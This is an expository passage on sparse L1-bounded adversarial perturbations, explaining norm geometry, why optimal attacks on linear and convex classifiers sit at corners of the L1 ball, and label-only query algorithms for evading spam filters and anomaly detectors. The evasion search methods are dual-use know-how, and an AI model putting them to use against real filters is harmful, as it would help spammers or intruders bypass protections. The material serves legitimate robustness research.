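# Sparse L1-bounded adversarial perturbations and the corners of the L1 ball

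## Sparse perturbations, norms and the shape of the L1 ball

An adversarial example is an input, most often an image, that someone has altered slightly so that a machine-learning classifier puts it in the wrong class. Researchers limit the size of these alterations, and how they measure size influences what the alterations look like. A limit on the largest single change tends to produce faint noise over the whole image, while a limit on the total change, or on the number of pixels changed, often produces a few strong dots. The usual explanation for the dots is geometric. All alterations within a given total form a shape with corners, and each corner represents a change to just one number in the image. As the limit increases, the shape grows, and it supposedly first meets the region of wrong answers at a corner.

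### Classifiers, margins and two ways to pose an attack

A classifier takes an input x, here a list of d numbers between 0 and 1, and computes a score for each class. Its prediction is the class with the highest score. If y is the correct class and $f_c(x)$ the score of class c, the margin is

$$m(x) = f_y(x) - \max_{c \neq y} f_c(x).$$

A picture x of a cat that scores 5 for cat, 3 for dog and 1 for fox has a margin m(x) of 5 − 3 = 2. The inputs with a margin of zero make up the decision boundary. An attacker adds a perturbation δ to the input and succeeds if m(x + δ) is below zero, whichever wrong class scores highest.

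The attacker wants a low margin and a small perturbation, and the two aims pull against each other. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, a comparison of more than a hundred attack implementations, sort attacks by which aim they hold fixed. A MinNorm attack looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the class. A FixedBudget attack accepts any perturbation up to a size ε and looks for the one that does the most damage:

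$$\text{MinNorm: } \min_\delta \|\delta\| \text{ with } m(x+\delta) \le 0, \qquad \text{FixedBudget: } \min_\delta m(x+\delta) \text{ with } \|\delta\| \le \varepsilon.$$

In both cases x + δ must remain a valid image. *Adversarial Pruning* (2024) uses the names minimum-norm and maximum-confidence for the same pair.

MinNorm and FixedBudget give the same answer about whether an attack is possible within a given budget. If the decision boundary lies at distance 2.3, every budget below 2.3 is too small. However, the two problems can produce different perturbations. MinNorm finds the closest point on the boundary, while FixedBudget finds the most strongly misclassified point within the budget, and one perturbation can be sparse when the other is not.

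### Four measures of size

Everything so far depends on how we measure δ. Four measures are common, and a vector with four entries is enough to show how they differ.

| Measure | Definition | Value for δ = (0.6, 0, −0.3, 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| L0 count | number of nonzero entries | 3 |
| L1 norm | sum of absolute values | 1.1 |
| L2 norm | square root of the sum of squares | 0.7 |
| L∞ norm | largest absolute value | 0.6 |

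The L0 count is not strictly a norm. Doubling a vector doubles its norm but leaves the count at 3, which is why Bittar, Chancelier and De Lara (2021) call the count a pseudonorm in *Best Convex Lower Approximations of the l0 Pseudonorm on Unit Balls*. Cinà and colleagues note that the measures, in the order the table lists them, yield sparse to increasingly dense perturbations.

*How Much Do $\ell_1$ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat, 2026) starts from the fact that an L1 budget fixes the total change but not how that change is distributed across coordinates. With a budget of 1, an attacker can push one number from 0 to 1, or a hundred numbers by 0.01 each. The L1 norm is 1 in both cases, but spreading the change raises the L0 count from 1 to 100 and lowers the L2 norm from 1 to 0.1 and the largest change from 1 to 0.01. Concentration is how much of the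 total change falls on a few coordinates.

Each pixel in a colour image has three coordinates, one each for red, green and blue, so a 32 by 32 image has 1,024 pixels but d = 3,072 coordinates. Turning a black pixel white changes all three of its coordinates, and the perturbation has an L1 norm of 3. Changing only one coordinate can turn that pixel red, green or blue, but not white. An attacker who may change k pixels can therefore change up to 3k coordinates, so a result about one pixel is a weaker statement about sparsity than a result about one coordinate.

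### Balls, corners and faces

The ball of a norm is the set of all perturbations whose norm is at most ε. Each ball is convex, meaning it contains the line segment between any two of its points. An extreme point of a convex set is one that does not lie strictly between two other points of the set. Where the set has flat sides, its extreme points are its corners.

With three coordinates, the L1 ball is an octahedron with 6 corners, the L∞ ball is a cube with 8, and the L2 ball is round. With d coordinates, the L1 ball has 2d corners, because each corner puts the whole budget on one coordinate, with a plus or a minus sign. The L∞ ball has $2^d$ corners, one for every choice of signs. For the small colour image above, the L1 ball has 6,144 corners, while the number of corners of the L∞ ball is 925 digits long.

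The corners of the L∞ ball change every coordinate by the full ε, so they are as far from sparse as a perturbation can be. The L1 ball favours sparsity because its corners lie on the coordinate axes, not just because it has corners. The L2 ball has no flat sides, so every point on its surface is extreme. It also looks the same after any rotation, so sparse directions have no special place on it.

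Chandrasekaran, Recht and colleagues (2010), in *The Convex Geometry of Linear Inverse Problems*, describe the L1 ball as the smallest convex set that contains every vector with a single nonzero coordinate of a given size. These vectors are the ball's corners, and every perturbation in the ball is a weighted average of them. The example vector, (0.6, 0, −0.3, 0.2), has an L1 norm of 1.1, so it lies on the surface of the ball with ε = 1.1. It is a weighted average of the corners (1.1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 0, −1.1, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1.1), with weights 6/11, 3/11 and 2/11.

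These three corners span a face, a flat piece of the surface. Besides its corners, the octahedron has 12 edges and 8 triangles. A point in the middle of an edge changes two coordinates, and a point inside a triangle changes three. In any dimension, the L0 count of a perturbation on the surface of the L1 ball equals the number of corners of the smallest face that contains it. Sparse perturbations therefore lie on faces with few corners, and the sparsest, which change one coordinate, lie at the corners themselves. *Geometry of Sparsity-Inducing Norms* (2025) extends the idea to other balls, which it builds from the projections of a chosen norm's ball onto the subspaces of k-sparse vectors.

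An L0 budget limits how many coordinates the attacker may change. With two coordinates and a budget of one, the attacker may move only along one axis or the other. Unlike the L1 ball, this set is not convex, because (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both within the budget but their midpoint, (0.5, 0.5), changes two coordinates and exceeds it. The budget also does not limit the size of a change, so only the range of valid pixel values keeps the set bounded.

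### Why L1 stands in for L0

An attacker who wants to change as few coordinates as possible should minimise the L0 count directly. Modas, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2018) point out in *SparseFool* that this problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every instance in reasonable time. Trying all supports (the sets of coordinates to change) soon becomes impractical, because 3,072 coordinates contain more than two quadrillion sets of five. They write that the most common workaround is to minimise the L1 norm instead, which is a convex problem as long as the constraints are linear.

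The L1 norm is a justified substitute for the L0 count because, on the L∞ ball of radius 1, it is the count's convex envelope, the largest convex function that nowhere exceeds it. For a single coordinate t between −1 and 1, the L0 count is 0 at t = 0 and 1 everywhere else. The largest convex function that nowhere exceeds this count is |t|, which is 0 at t = 0 and reaches 1 only at t = ±1. Summing |t| over all coordinates gives the L1 norm.

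This result depends on the region. Chandrasekaran and colleagues warn that on the L2 ball, the convex envelope of L0 is very different from the L1 norm. But Bittar and colleagues show that if the underestimate has to be a norm, L1 is the tightest one on the unit ball of any of the usual norms. L1 is therefore a good substitute for L0 in a definite sense, but one that involves only the two functions and not a classifier.

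The picture of a ball that grows until a corner touches something comes from sparse recovery, the problem of reconstructing a signal with few nonzero entries from fewer linear measurements than the signal has entries. The signals that fit the measurements form a flat set, and the one with the smallest norm is the reconstruction. *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (Lu, 2026) gives an example in which minimising the L1 norm reconstructs the sparse signal with much lower error than minimising the L2 norm.

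Chandrasekaran and colleagues show that roughly 2s log(p/s) + 5s/4 random measurements are enough for L1 minimisation to recover a signal with s nonzero entries out of p exactly, with high probability. For 10 nonzero entries out of 3,072, that is about 127 measurements. The probability is over the random measurements, and the constraint is flat. The guarantee does not automatically extend to a decision boundary, which is produced by training and may be curved.

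### The corner claim and its three readings

Research on adversarial attacks adopted this picture, replacing the measurements with the decision boundary. In *LSDAT*, which presents an attack that uses only predicted classes, Esmaeili, Edraki and colleagues (2021) write that an L1 ball gradually enlarged around an image is "highly likely" to meet the boundary at a sharp corner. They call this a well-known property of L1 contours. At least three different claims go by that description, and each can be true or false independently of the others.

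The *crossing claim* is that, at a fixed budget, if any perturbation in the ball changes the class, then some corner changes it too. A corner puts the whole budget on one coordinate. If the claim held for a classifier, testing the 2d corners would be enough to tell whether an image is safe at that budget. For the small colour image, that means testing 6,144 inputs.

The *first-contact claim* is that as ε grows from zero, the ball first touches the boundary at a corner, and perhaps at other points as well. Each corner moves outward along its own axis, so the claim means that changing a single coordinate can reach the boundary at the smallest possible L1 distance.

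The *sparse-optimum claim* is that, for a fixed budget, the perturbation that lowers the margin most changes only a few of the d coordinates. "Few" is a matter of degree. A perturbation that changes 40 of 3,072 coordinates is sparse by most standards, but one at a corner of the L1 ball changes only a single coordinate.

If the crossing claim holds at every budget, it holds at the budget where the ball first touches the wrong class, so the first-contact claim follows. The reverse does not follow. If the wrong class occupies a thin band, for example, the corner that first touched the band passes through it as the budget grows and reaches the far side, where the classifier is right again. The smaller change to the same coordinate still causes a misclassification and lies inside the ball, but it is no longer a corner.

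The sparse-optimum claim can also hold when the other two are false. If a classifier errs only when two particular coordinates change together, no corner of the L1 ball succeeds at any budget, yet the best perturbation changes only two coordinates out of thousands. Experiments in which L1 attacks return sparse perturbations therefore support the sparse-optimum claim, but they do not show whether corners explain the sparsity. For images, all three claims must also account for the limited range of each coordinate. A coordinate between 0 and 1 cannot change by more than 1, so adding a corner of the plain L1 ball with a budget above 1 never produces a valid image.

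Even where the crossing claim is true, it guarantees only that at least one corner succeeds, not that most do. *How many perturbations break this model?* (2022) similarly distinguishes, for attacks in general, whether a successful perturbation exists from how large the set of successful ones is. If only one of the 6,144 corners crosses the boundary, an attacker who can find it always succeeds, while one who picks a corner at random succeeds about once in 6,000 tries.

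### Scoring an attack

The attack success rate is the share of correctly classified inputs that the attack makes the classifier misclassify. Robust accuracy is the share of all inputs that the classifier still gets right under attack. If a classifier gets 900 of 1,000 images right and an attack makes it misclassify 720 of those, the success rate is 80% and the robust accuracy is 18%. Shirian and colleagues use these definitions. Cinà and colleagues divide by all inputs and count the 100 initial errors as successes with perturbations of size zero, which gives a success rate of 82% for the same attack. Success rates from different papers are therefore comparable only if the papers define them the same way.

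Robust accuracy depends on the perturbation budget ε, so a curve over all budgets is more informative than a single value. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) argue for such curves because those of two models can cross, which changes their ranking. A MinNorm attack yields the whole curve in one run, because robust accuracy at each ε is the fraction of inputs whose smallest successful perturbation is larger than ε. A FixedBudget attack needs a new run for every point on the curve.

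Measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on true robust accuracy, because an attack can miss a perturbation that exists. Scionis and colleagues stress that such misses lead to overestimates of robustness. Imperfect attacks also limit the evidence about the corner claim. A failed search for sparse perturbations does not show that there are none, and a sparse perturbation that an attack returns may not be the smallest one.

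Gradient masking is a common cause of such failures. Many attacks use the gradient, the list of rates at which the margin responds to each coordinate, to guide their search. A model masks its gradient when the gradient is uninformative even though adversarial inputs exist nearby. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) gives an example of a disrupted search on text classifiers. Rescaling a model's scores made it extremely over- or underconfident without changing any predicted class. Every input that fooled the original model therefore still fooled the rescaled one, yet the attacks succeeded less often.

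The attacker's access to the model also matters. A white-box attacker can compute the model's gradients and use them to estimate immediately which coordinate is most promising. A score-based attacker submits inputs and reads the scores, so it can compare two corners by how far each lowers the margin, using one query per corner. A label-only attacker, which Esmaeili and colleagues call decision-based, sees only the predicted class, so it cannot distinguish a corner that almost reaches the boundary from one that leaves the margin unchanged.

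## Linear classifiers and the single most sensitive coordinate

A linear classifier for two classes computes its margin as a weighted sum of the input's coordinates plus a constant:

$$m(x) = w \cdot x + b = w_1x_1 + \dots + w_dx_d + b.$$

Adding a perturbation δ to any image x changes the margin by w · δ. The weight $w_i$ is therefore the margin's sensitivity to coordinate i, and the decision boundary is flat (a hyperplane). The corner claim is a theorem for such a boundary, provided that limits on pixel values do not restrict the perturbation.

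### The distance to a flat boundary

Suppose the classifier is right about x, so that m(x) is positive. The attacker has to find a δ for which w · δ is −m(x) or lower. Two inequalities limit what an L1 budget can achieve:

$$|w \cdot \delta| \;\le\; \sum_i |w_i|\,|\delta_i| \;\le\; \max_i |w_i| \cdot \sum_i |\delta_i|.$$

The left inequality holds with equality when all the terms $w_i\delta_i$ have the same sign, so none of them cancel. The right inequality holds with equality when δ changes only coordinates with the largest absolute weight. No perturbation with an L1 norm below m(x) / max|w_i| can reach the boundary, but moving a coordinate with the largest absolute weight by exactly that amount in the right direction reaches it.

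The same reasoning works for any norm once the largest weight gives way to the dual norm of w, which is the largest value of w · δ over all δ of norm at most 1:

$$\text{distance from } x \text{ to the boundary} = \frac{m(x)}{\|w\|_*}, \qquad \|w\|_* = \max_{\|\delta\| \le 1} w \cdot \delta.$$

The L1 and L∞ norms are dual to each other, and the L2 norm is its own dual. *Arbitrary-Norm Separating Plane* (Mangasarian, 1997) fits planes that separate two sets of points, using a closed form for the point on a plane nearest to a given point in an arbitrary norm.

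Take w = (3, 1, −2) and a margin of 1.2.

| Norm | Dual norm of w | Distance | Perturbation that attains it |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | largest absolute weight, 3 | 0.4 | (−0.4, 0, 0) |
| L2 | √14 ≈ 3.742 | 0.321 | (−0.257, −0.086, 0.171) |
| L∞ | 3 + 1 + 2 = 6 | 0.2 | (−0.2, −0.2, 0.2) |

Each perturbation lowers the margin by 1.2. The distances are not comparable because each is measured in a different norm. For example, the L∞ solution has the smallest distance in the table, but its L1 norm is 0.6, 50% larger than that of the L1 solution.

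The other Lp norms lie between these cases and take the p-th root of the sum of the p-th powers of the absolute changes. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) restates a lemma by Melachrinoudis that gives the smallest perturbation for all of them. The size of the change to coordinate i is proportional to $|w_i|^{q-1}$, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. In the example, the three changes are in the ratio 3 : 1 : 2 for p = 2 and 9 : 1 : 4 for p = 1.5. For p = 1.1 the ratio is 59,049 : 1 : 1,024, so the first coordinate accounts for over 98% of the total change. The other two coordinates still change slightly, and their changes become exactly zero only at p = 1.

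The numerator of the formula is also limited. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) shows, for L2 distances, that when two classes have nearly the same mean image, any linear classifier with a low error rate must also have low robustness. The inequalities above give an L1 counterpart. If misclassified inputs count as having negative distance and the two classes are weighted equally, the average L1 distance to the boundary is at most half the L1 distance between the class means, for any choice of w.

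### Which corners cross, and when

A corner of the L1 ball that moves coordinate i in the harmful direction reaches the decision boundary when the budget equals m(x)/|w_i|. In the example, that happens at 0.4 for the first coordinate, 0.6 for the third and 1.2 for the second. The other three corners move away from the boundary, so they don't cross it at any budget. One of the six corners therefore succeeds with a budget of 0.5, two succeed with 0.7, and three succeed with any budget above 1.2.

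For a linear classifier, the crossing claim and the first-contact claim both hold. If any δ within the budget lowers the margin by m(x), then the corner on the coordinate with the largest weight lowers it by at least as much. That corner is also the first to touch the decision boundary. MinNorm and FixedBudget attacks change the same coordinate and differ only in how far they move it.

When weights tie for the largest absolute value, some optimal perturbations change more than one coordinate. With w = (3, 1, −3), the corners (−0.4, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0.4) touch the boundary at the same budget, and so does every point on the edge between them, such as (−0.2, 0, 0.2). If all d weights have the same absolute value, a whole face with d corners touches at once, and an attacker can change every coordinate by ε/d and do as well as with a single large change. The theorem guarantees only that at least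 one optimum is sparse. Near-ties also matter in practice. If the third weight were −2.99, splitting the change equally between the first and third coordinates would raise the required budget from 0.4 to only about 0.4007.

Without limits on the coordinates, the L1 solution also solves the L0 problem, which is NP-hard in general. A large enough change to any coordinate with a nonzero weight can move the input across a flat boundary, so the smallest possible L0 count is 1. Minimising the L1 norm selects the one-coordinate attack that requires the smallest change.

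With more than two classes, there is a flat boundary between the correct class and each rival. The L1 distance to each boundary is the gap between the two classes' scores divided by the largest absolute difference between their weights on any one coordinate. The attacker chooses the nearest boundary and can still reach it by changing a single coordinate. The nearest boundary may not be the one with the runner-up class. If "dog" trails "cat" by 1.0 with a largest weight difference of 2, and "fox" trails "cat" by 1.5 with a largest weight difference of 5, the distance is 0.5 for "dog" and 0.3 for "fox".

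Spam filtering is a practical example of this geometry. *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings* (2017) considers a filter whose features record how often certain terms occur in an email, and a spammer who wants to change as few words as possible. It models this aim with an L1 distance and calls the result a sparse attack. An L2 attack on an image, by contrast, slightly blurs it. If some features are harder to change than others, the best one to change is the one with the largest ratio of weight to difficulty, rather than the largest weight.

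The attacker does not need to know the weights. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek give efficient algorithms for reverse-engineering linear classifiers and demonstrate them on spam data. For continuous features, an attacker who sees only the label can move each coordinate up and down in turn and record how far it moves before the label flips. That distance is m(x)/|w_i|, so the coordinate that flips the label soonest has the largest |w_i|. For the small colour image with 3,072 coordinates, this takes at most 6,144 searches, one in each direction per coordinate.

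### Linear functions and extreme points

The L1 result is a special case of a fact about linear functions: over any compact convex set, meaning one that is closed and bounded as well as convex, a linear function reaches its maximum at an extreme point. The proof takes two steps. Every point z of such a set is a weighted average of extreme points $v_1, \dots, v_n$, with positive weights $\lambda_j$ that sum to 1. A linear function carries the average through:

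$$w \cdot z = \sum_j \lambda_j \,(w \cdot v_j) \;\le\; \max_j \, w \cdot v_j.$$

An average cannot exceed the largest value in it, so some extreme point gives a value at least as large as z does. If z is a maximum, all the $v_j$ must be maxima too, which is why tied maxima form a whole face. Replacing w with −w gives the same result for the minimum, which an attacker seeks in order to lower the margin.

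The argument does not depend on sparsity, and the optimum is also an extreme point for the L∞ and L2 balls. On the L∞ ball, the best point is −ε sign(w), the familiar sign-of-gradient step. It is a corner, like the L1 solution, but it moves every coordinate with nonzero weight by the full ε against the sign of that weight. On the L2 ball, the best point is −εw/‖w‖₂, which moves each coordinate in proportion to its weight.

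Gradient attacks on neural networks use these solutions by treating the model as linear within each step. In *Mind the Box*, Croce and Hein (2021) derive the steps for the three balls this way and note that the L1 step, which changes a single coordinate, works badly when the attacker has few iterations. That one step is the complete attack on a linear classifier, but a network's gradient changes along the way, and changing one coordinate at a time makes slow progress. Modas and colleagues also begin with the largest absolute weight when they approximate a network's boundary by a plane.

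### The lasso picture

Statisticians know the picture of a growing shape meeting a corner from the lasso, a regression method that Robert Tibshirani named in 1996. The lasso chooses coefficients β that minimise the squared prediction error while keeping the L1 norm of β within a limit. Textbook drawings show an ellipse of constant error, centred on the unrestricted solution, expanding until it touches a diamond-shaped L1 ball. The two often touch where some coefficients are exactly zero, so the lasso selects variables as well as estimating their coefficients.

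The lasso closely resembles a sparse attack, but their solutions can differ because squared error is curved and a linear margin is not. Suppose the predictors are uncorrelated and equally scaled, and the unrestricted coefficients are (3, 1, −2). With an L1 limit of 2, the lasso solution is the point of the L1 ball nearest to (3, 1, −2) in L2 distance, which is (1.5, 0, −0.5), a point on an edge. Maximising the linear function 3β₁ + β₂ − 2β₃ over the same ball gives (2, 0, 0), a corner.

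The difference comes from diminishing returns. Each increase in the first coefficient removes less squared error than the last, until increasing the third coefficient removes more. The lasso solution in this example is therefore at a corner only when the limit is 1 or less. A linear margin changes at a constant rate along each coordinate, so the coordinate that is best at the start remains best for the whole budget. The lasso example gives reason to expect few nonzero entries in general, but the stronger claim that one entry is enough depends on the boundary being flat.

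### What high dimension does to the comparison

The theorem guarantees one good corner, but how much better it is than the other corners or random noise depends on the weights. To get a sense of scale, suppose the 3,072 weights are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, and consider four kinds of perturbation with L1 norm ε.

| Perturbation | Effect on the margin |
|---|---|
| Best corner | lowers it by 3.73ε on average |
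| Budget spread evenly, every sign chosen to do harm | lowers it by about 0.80ε |
| Corner chosen at random | moves it by 0.80ε on average, up or down |
| Point chosen uniformly from the ball | moves it by 0.020ε on average, up or down |

The best corner lowers the margin by ε times the largest absolute weight. A single standard normal weight exceeds 3.69 in absolute value with probability about 1 in 4,400. The chance that none of 3,072 weights does so is one half, so 3.69 is the median of the largest absolute weight. The mean is slightly higher, 3.73, because the distribution has a longer upper tail. For a randomly chosen corner, the average effect size is ε times the mean absolute value of a standard normal variable, √(2/π) ≈ 0.80. Half of the corners raise the margin, so the average signed effect over all corners is zero.

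The random point takes a little more work. The absolute changes to the d coordinates, together with whatever part of the budget remains unused, divide ε into d + 1 random parts, like a stick cut at d random places. The mean square of one part is 2ε²/((d+1)(d+2)). Since the signs are independent, the cross terms average to zero and the variance of w · δ is the squared L2 norm of w times this figure. That squared norm is about 3,072, so the standard deviation is

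$$\varepsilon\sqrt{\frac{2 \cdot 3072}{3073 \cdot 3074}} \approx 0.026\,\varepsilon.$$

The sum is nearly normal, so its average size is 0.80 times the standard deviation, or 0.020ε.

The effect of a random corner has a standard deviation of 1.0ε, about 39 times that of a random point. The best corner's effect is about 146 times the random point's standard deviation. Most of that gap, the factor of 39, comes from putting the whole budget on one coordinate instead of spreading it across coordinates with random signs. Choosing the right coordinate and sign contributes the remaining factor of 3.73.

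An attacker who knows the signs of the weights can spread the perturbation evenly over all 3,072 coordinates and still shift the margin more than a fifth as much as the best corner does, because every change pushes the margin the same way. The changes in a random point mostly cancel, so it shifts the margin much less. The fraction is this large at least in this model, where no weight is far larger than the rest.

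Exceptional corners are also rare. At twice the smallest budget that works, about 190 of the 6,144 corners (3%) cross the boundary. To succeed with a probability of 1.5%, an attacker needs about 1.7 times the minimum budget when picking corners at random, and about 67 times the minimum when drawing points uniformly from the ball.

### Published results on random noise

Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, prove a general version of this comparison. They fix a small probability and ask how large an Lp ball must be before a uniformly random point from it changes the predicted class that often. They then divide this radius by the distance to the boundary in the same norm. For a linear classifier and p = 1, the ratio is, up to constants that depend only on the chosen probability,

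$$d\,\frac{\|w\|_\infty}{\|w\|_2}.$$

The expression ranges from √d, when all weights have the same absolute value, to d, when only one weight is nonzero. For 3,072 coordinates, the range is 55 to 3,072, and the normal weights above give about 207. Random L1 noise is therefore a weak attack on every linear classifier, even one whose tied weights make half of all corners equally good. It is weakest when only one weight is nonzero, because a random point puts only a tiny share of the budget on that coordinate. In the same case, the corresponding ratio for p = ∞ is 1, because L∞ noise can move that coordinate by the full budget regardless of how it moves the others.

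For a randomly oriented w, Franceschi and colleagues show that the ratio grows like √d for every p above 1, and like √(2d ln d) for p = 1. The extra logarithm comes from the largest weight, which grows slowly with d. These are limits for large d. At d = 3,072, the p = 1 formula corresponds to a largest weight of 4.01, about 7% above the average of 3.73 for the largest of 3,072 normal weights.

L1 noise is more uneven than L2 or L∞ noise, but a typical draw is far from a corner of the L1 ball. In 3,072 dimensions, its largest change averages about 0.3% of the budget, and the largest 19% of the changes, about 570 coordinates, make up half of the total. Even so, L1 noise has been described as sparse and compared with salt-and-pepper noise, the black and white dots that a faulty sensor produces.

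They tested the prediction on trained models. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, they trained a linear classifier to separate 0–4 from 5–9, and it reached 84% accuracy. For 1,000 test images and a range of values of p, they searched for the radius at which 1.5% of random points changed the classifier's output. The measured radii lay between the theoretical bounds. They were close to an estimate that assumes a randomly oriented w, with one constant, 0.72, fitted to the data. They then tested VGG-19, a deep network, on 200 ImageNet photographs. With the same constant, the estimate was again close for every value of p they tried.

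The MNIST result is the more direct check because the distance to a flat boundary has an exact formula. For VGG-19, the distance had to be estimated with an attack, and the theory applies only if the boundary is nearly flat around the image. A flat approximation can also hold for random noise but fail for a concentrated perturbation, because a step along one axis may leave the region where the approximation is accurate.

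## Convex classes, with a proof and a counterexample

The corner guarantee for flat boundaries also holds for a curved boundary if the inputs in the correct class form a convex set. For every perturbation that leaves the set, some corner with the same L1 norm leaves it too. If the wrong class is convex instead, the growing L1 ball may first meet that class in the middle of a face, and the corners may never enter the class. Both facts come from research on evading spam filters and intrusion detectors.

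### The evasion problem

Lowd and Meek posed the underlying problem in 2005. A filter blocks a spammer's message, and the spammer wants the lowest-cost altered version that gets through. The cost is a weighted L1 norm of the changes, since deleting the product's name hurts an advertisement more than deleting most other words. Lowd and Meek call this version's cost the minimal adversarial cost. With equal weights, it is the L1 distance to the decision boundary. The spammer does not know how the filter works but can send messages to a test account and see which ones arrive, so this is a label-only attack.

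For linear filters with continuous features, searching along each coordinate solves this problem. But words are usually Boolean features, either present or absent. No feature can then change by more than 1, so one change is often not enough. Lowd and Meek prove that even deciding whether a given word can ever affect the filter's output is NP-complete. When all changes are weighted equally, their algorithm still guarantees at most twice the minimum number of changes. It starts from a legitimate message and undoes every unnecessary change. It then replaces pairs of changes with a single new change where possible, and stops when neither step helps.

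They tested this on two linear filters, a naive Bayes model and a maximum entropy model, trained on 500,000 hand-labelled Hotmail messages. With a list of 23,000 words to choose from, the attacks changed a median of 23 words against naive Bayes and 10 against maximum entropy, and used a median of 261,000 and 119,000 queries, respectively. With only the 1,000 most frequent words, the medians were 34 and 12 words, and 25,000 and 10,000 queries. No attack changed more than 1.5 times the minimum number of words. These figures exclude runs in which the attacker never found a first word that changed the verdict (16% for naive Bayes and 28% for maximum entropy).

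*Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) extends the problem from linear classifiers to any two-class classifier with at least one convex class. This family also includes anomaly detectors that accept everything inside a sphere, some quadratic classifiers, and any classifier with a class that is an intersection of half-spaces (the sets on one side of a plane). The features are continuous, and the attacker may query any point.

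### Leaving a convex class

Their Lemma 4 concerns an input x whose current class is convex. If some point at L1 distance C from x lies outside the class, then so does some corner of the L1 ball of radius C around x.

To prove this, take a perturbation δ with L1 norm C that leaves the class. For each coordinate i that δ changes, let $v_i$ be the corner that moves coordinate i by the whole amount C, in the same direction as δ does. Then δ is a weighted average of these corners:

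$$\delta = \sum_{i:\,\delta_i \neq 0} \frac{|\delta_i|}{C}\, v_i.$$

The weights are positive and sum to 1. If every x + $v_i$ were in the class, x + δ would be too by convexity, which contradicts the choice of δ, so at least one of these corners lies outside the class. If the L1 constraint multiplies each |$δ_i$| by $c_i$, the corners move coordinate i by C/$c_i$, and the rest of the proof is unchanged.

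The lemma implies that the crossing claim holds at every budget. Suppose a corner of the ball with budget C lies outside the class. Any point farther along the same axis is also outside, because a convex class containing both that point and x would contain the corner between them. Every larger ball therefore also has a corner outside the class. The proof also narrows the search for such a corner. If an attacker has a successful perturbation that changes 40 coordinates, at least one of the 40 corresponding corners must also succeed.

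For example, let x be the origin and the class be a disc of radius 1 centred at (0.2, 0). An attacker moving along the axes leaves the disc at four points.

| Direction | Exit point | L1 cost |
|---|---|---|
| left | (−0.8, 0) | 0.8 |
| up or down | (0, ±0.98) | 0.98 |
| right | (1.2, 0) | 1.2 |

The nearest exit in L1 distance is (−0.8, 0), and the lemma rules out a closer one elsewhere on the circle. In L∞ distance, the nearest exits are (−0.6, 0.6) and (−0.6, −0.6), which change both coordinates and have an L1 norm of 1.2.

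Spreading the perturbation across coordinates is worse here than at a flat boundary with tied weights, where an even split does as well as a corner. If the disc is centred at the origin, all four corners reach its edge with an L1 norm of 1, but an equal change to both coordinates needs an L1 norm of 1.41. For a ball of radius 1 in 3,072 dimensions, an equal change to every coordinate needs an L1 norm of about 55.

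We can also see the result by treating the convex class as an intersection of half-spaces. An attacker leaves the intersection by crossing any one of its bounding planes, and the smallest L1 change that crosses a plane can be made in a single coordinate. Each class of a multiclass linear classifier is such an intersection, with one plane for each other class.

The lemma supports the crossing and first-contact claims, but it does not by itself support the sparse-optimum claim, because it concerns only which side of the boundary a point is on. The margin could be lowest at a dense perturbation far beyond the boundary. If, for every level, the set of inputs with a margin above that level is convex, the same proof applies at each level, and some corner attains the lowest margin within the budget.

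### Searching the corners with labels alone

The lemma means we only need to test the 2d corners. If all the corners at L1 distance C have the original class, C is a lower bound on the distance to the boundary. If any corner has a different class, C is an upper bound. Nelson and colleagues use this test in a binary search they call multi-line search.

The search starts from a lower and an upper bound and tests their geometric mean. In the disc example, suppose the bounds are 0.5 and 2 and the search checks the directions in the order right, left, up, down.

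1. At cost 1, the right corner keeps its class and the left corner changes it. The upper bound becomes 1 and the search drops the right direction, since convexity guarantees that it keeps its class at every smaller cost.
2. At cost 0.71, the three remaining corners all keep their class, so the lower bound becomes 0.71.
3. At cost 0.84, the left corner changes class, so the upper bound becomes 0.84.

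After six queries, the attacker knows that the distance is between 0.71 and 0.84, and already has a successful perturbation at the upper end.

To get within a factor of 1 + η of the minimum cost, the search needs L rounds, where

$$L = \left\lceil \log_2 \frac{\log_2 (C_{\text{upper}}/C_{\text{lower}})}{\log_2(1+\eta)} \right\rceil,$$

and therefore at most 2dL queries. For 3,072 coordinates, initial bounds of 1 and 100 and a tolerance of 1%, L is 9, so the search takes at most 55,296 queries. An attacker without initial bounds can find them by testing the corners at rapidly shrinking or growing costs.

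Multi-line search can waste queries when the class is nearly round, because in many rounds all the corners keep their class and the search cannot drop any directions. Searching each direction to the end before starting the next wastes queries on elongated classes instead. Nelson and colleagues' K-step version combines the two. It follows one direction for K steps of binary search, then tests all the others at the new candidate lower bound. If they all keep their class, the search has made K steps of progress for one round of checks. If one of them changes class, the direction that the search had been following cannot be the cheapest, and the search drops it. With K close to √L, the number of queries is at most

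$$L + (2\lceil\sqrt{L}\,\rceil + 1)\cdot 2d.$$

In the example, this is 43,017, only 22% below the earlier maximum. The reduction grows with L, but L grows very slowly with the required accuracy, so the reduction will rarely be large in practice.

For any convex cost, no algorithm can guarantee success with fewer than max(d, L) queries. If the attacker makes fewer than d queries, the points that kept their class all lie in a flat set with no volume. The answers would then be the same whether the class is a thin sliver around that set, with an exit close to x, or a large ball whose exits are all far away. The L in the bound comes from the binary search, since each answer can at best halve the remaining gap on a logarithmic scale. For the small colour image, the lower bound is 3,072 queries, about a fourteenth of the K-step maximum.

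*Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson et al., 2010), a shorter account of the same results, lists obstacles that these counts leave out. The filter's responses may be noisy or only partly visible, and the attacker may not know all the features. Queries must also be real objects such as emails, and constructing an email with prescribed feature values is generally hard.

### Why L2 costs can need exponentially many queries

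The search is efficient for L1 because the whole ball is safe if all 2d of its corners are safe. An L2 ball is round, so checking finitely many of its points can't guarantee that the whole ball is safe.

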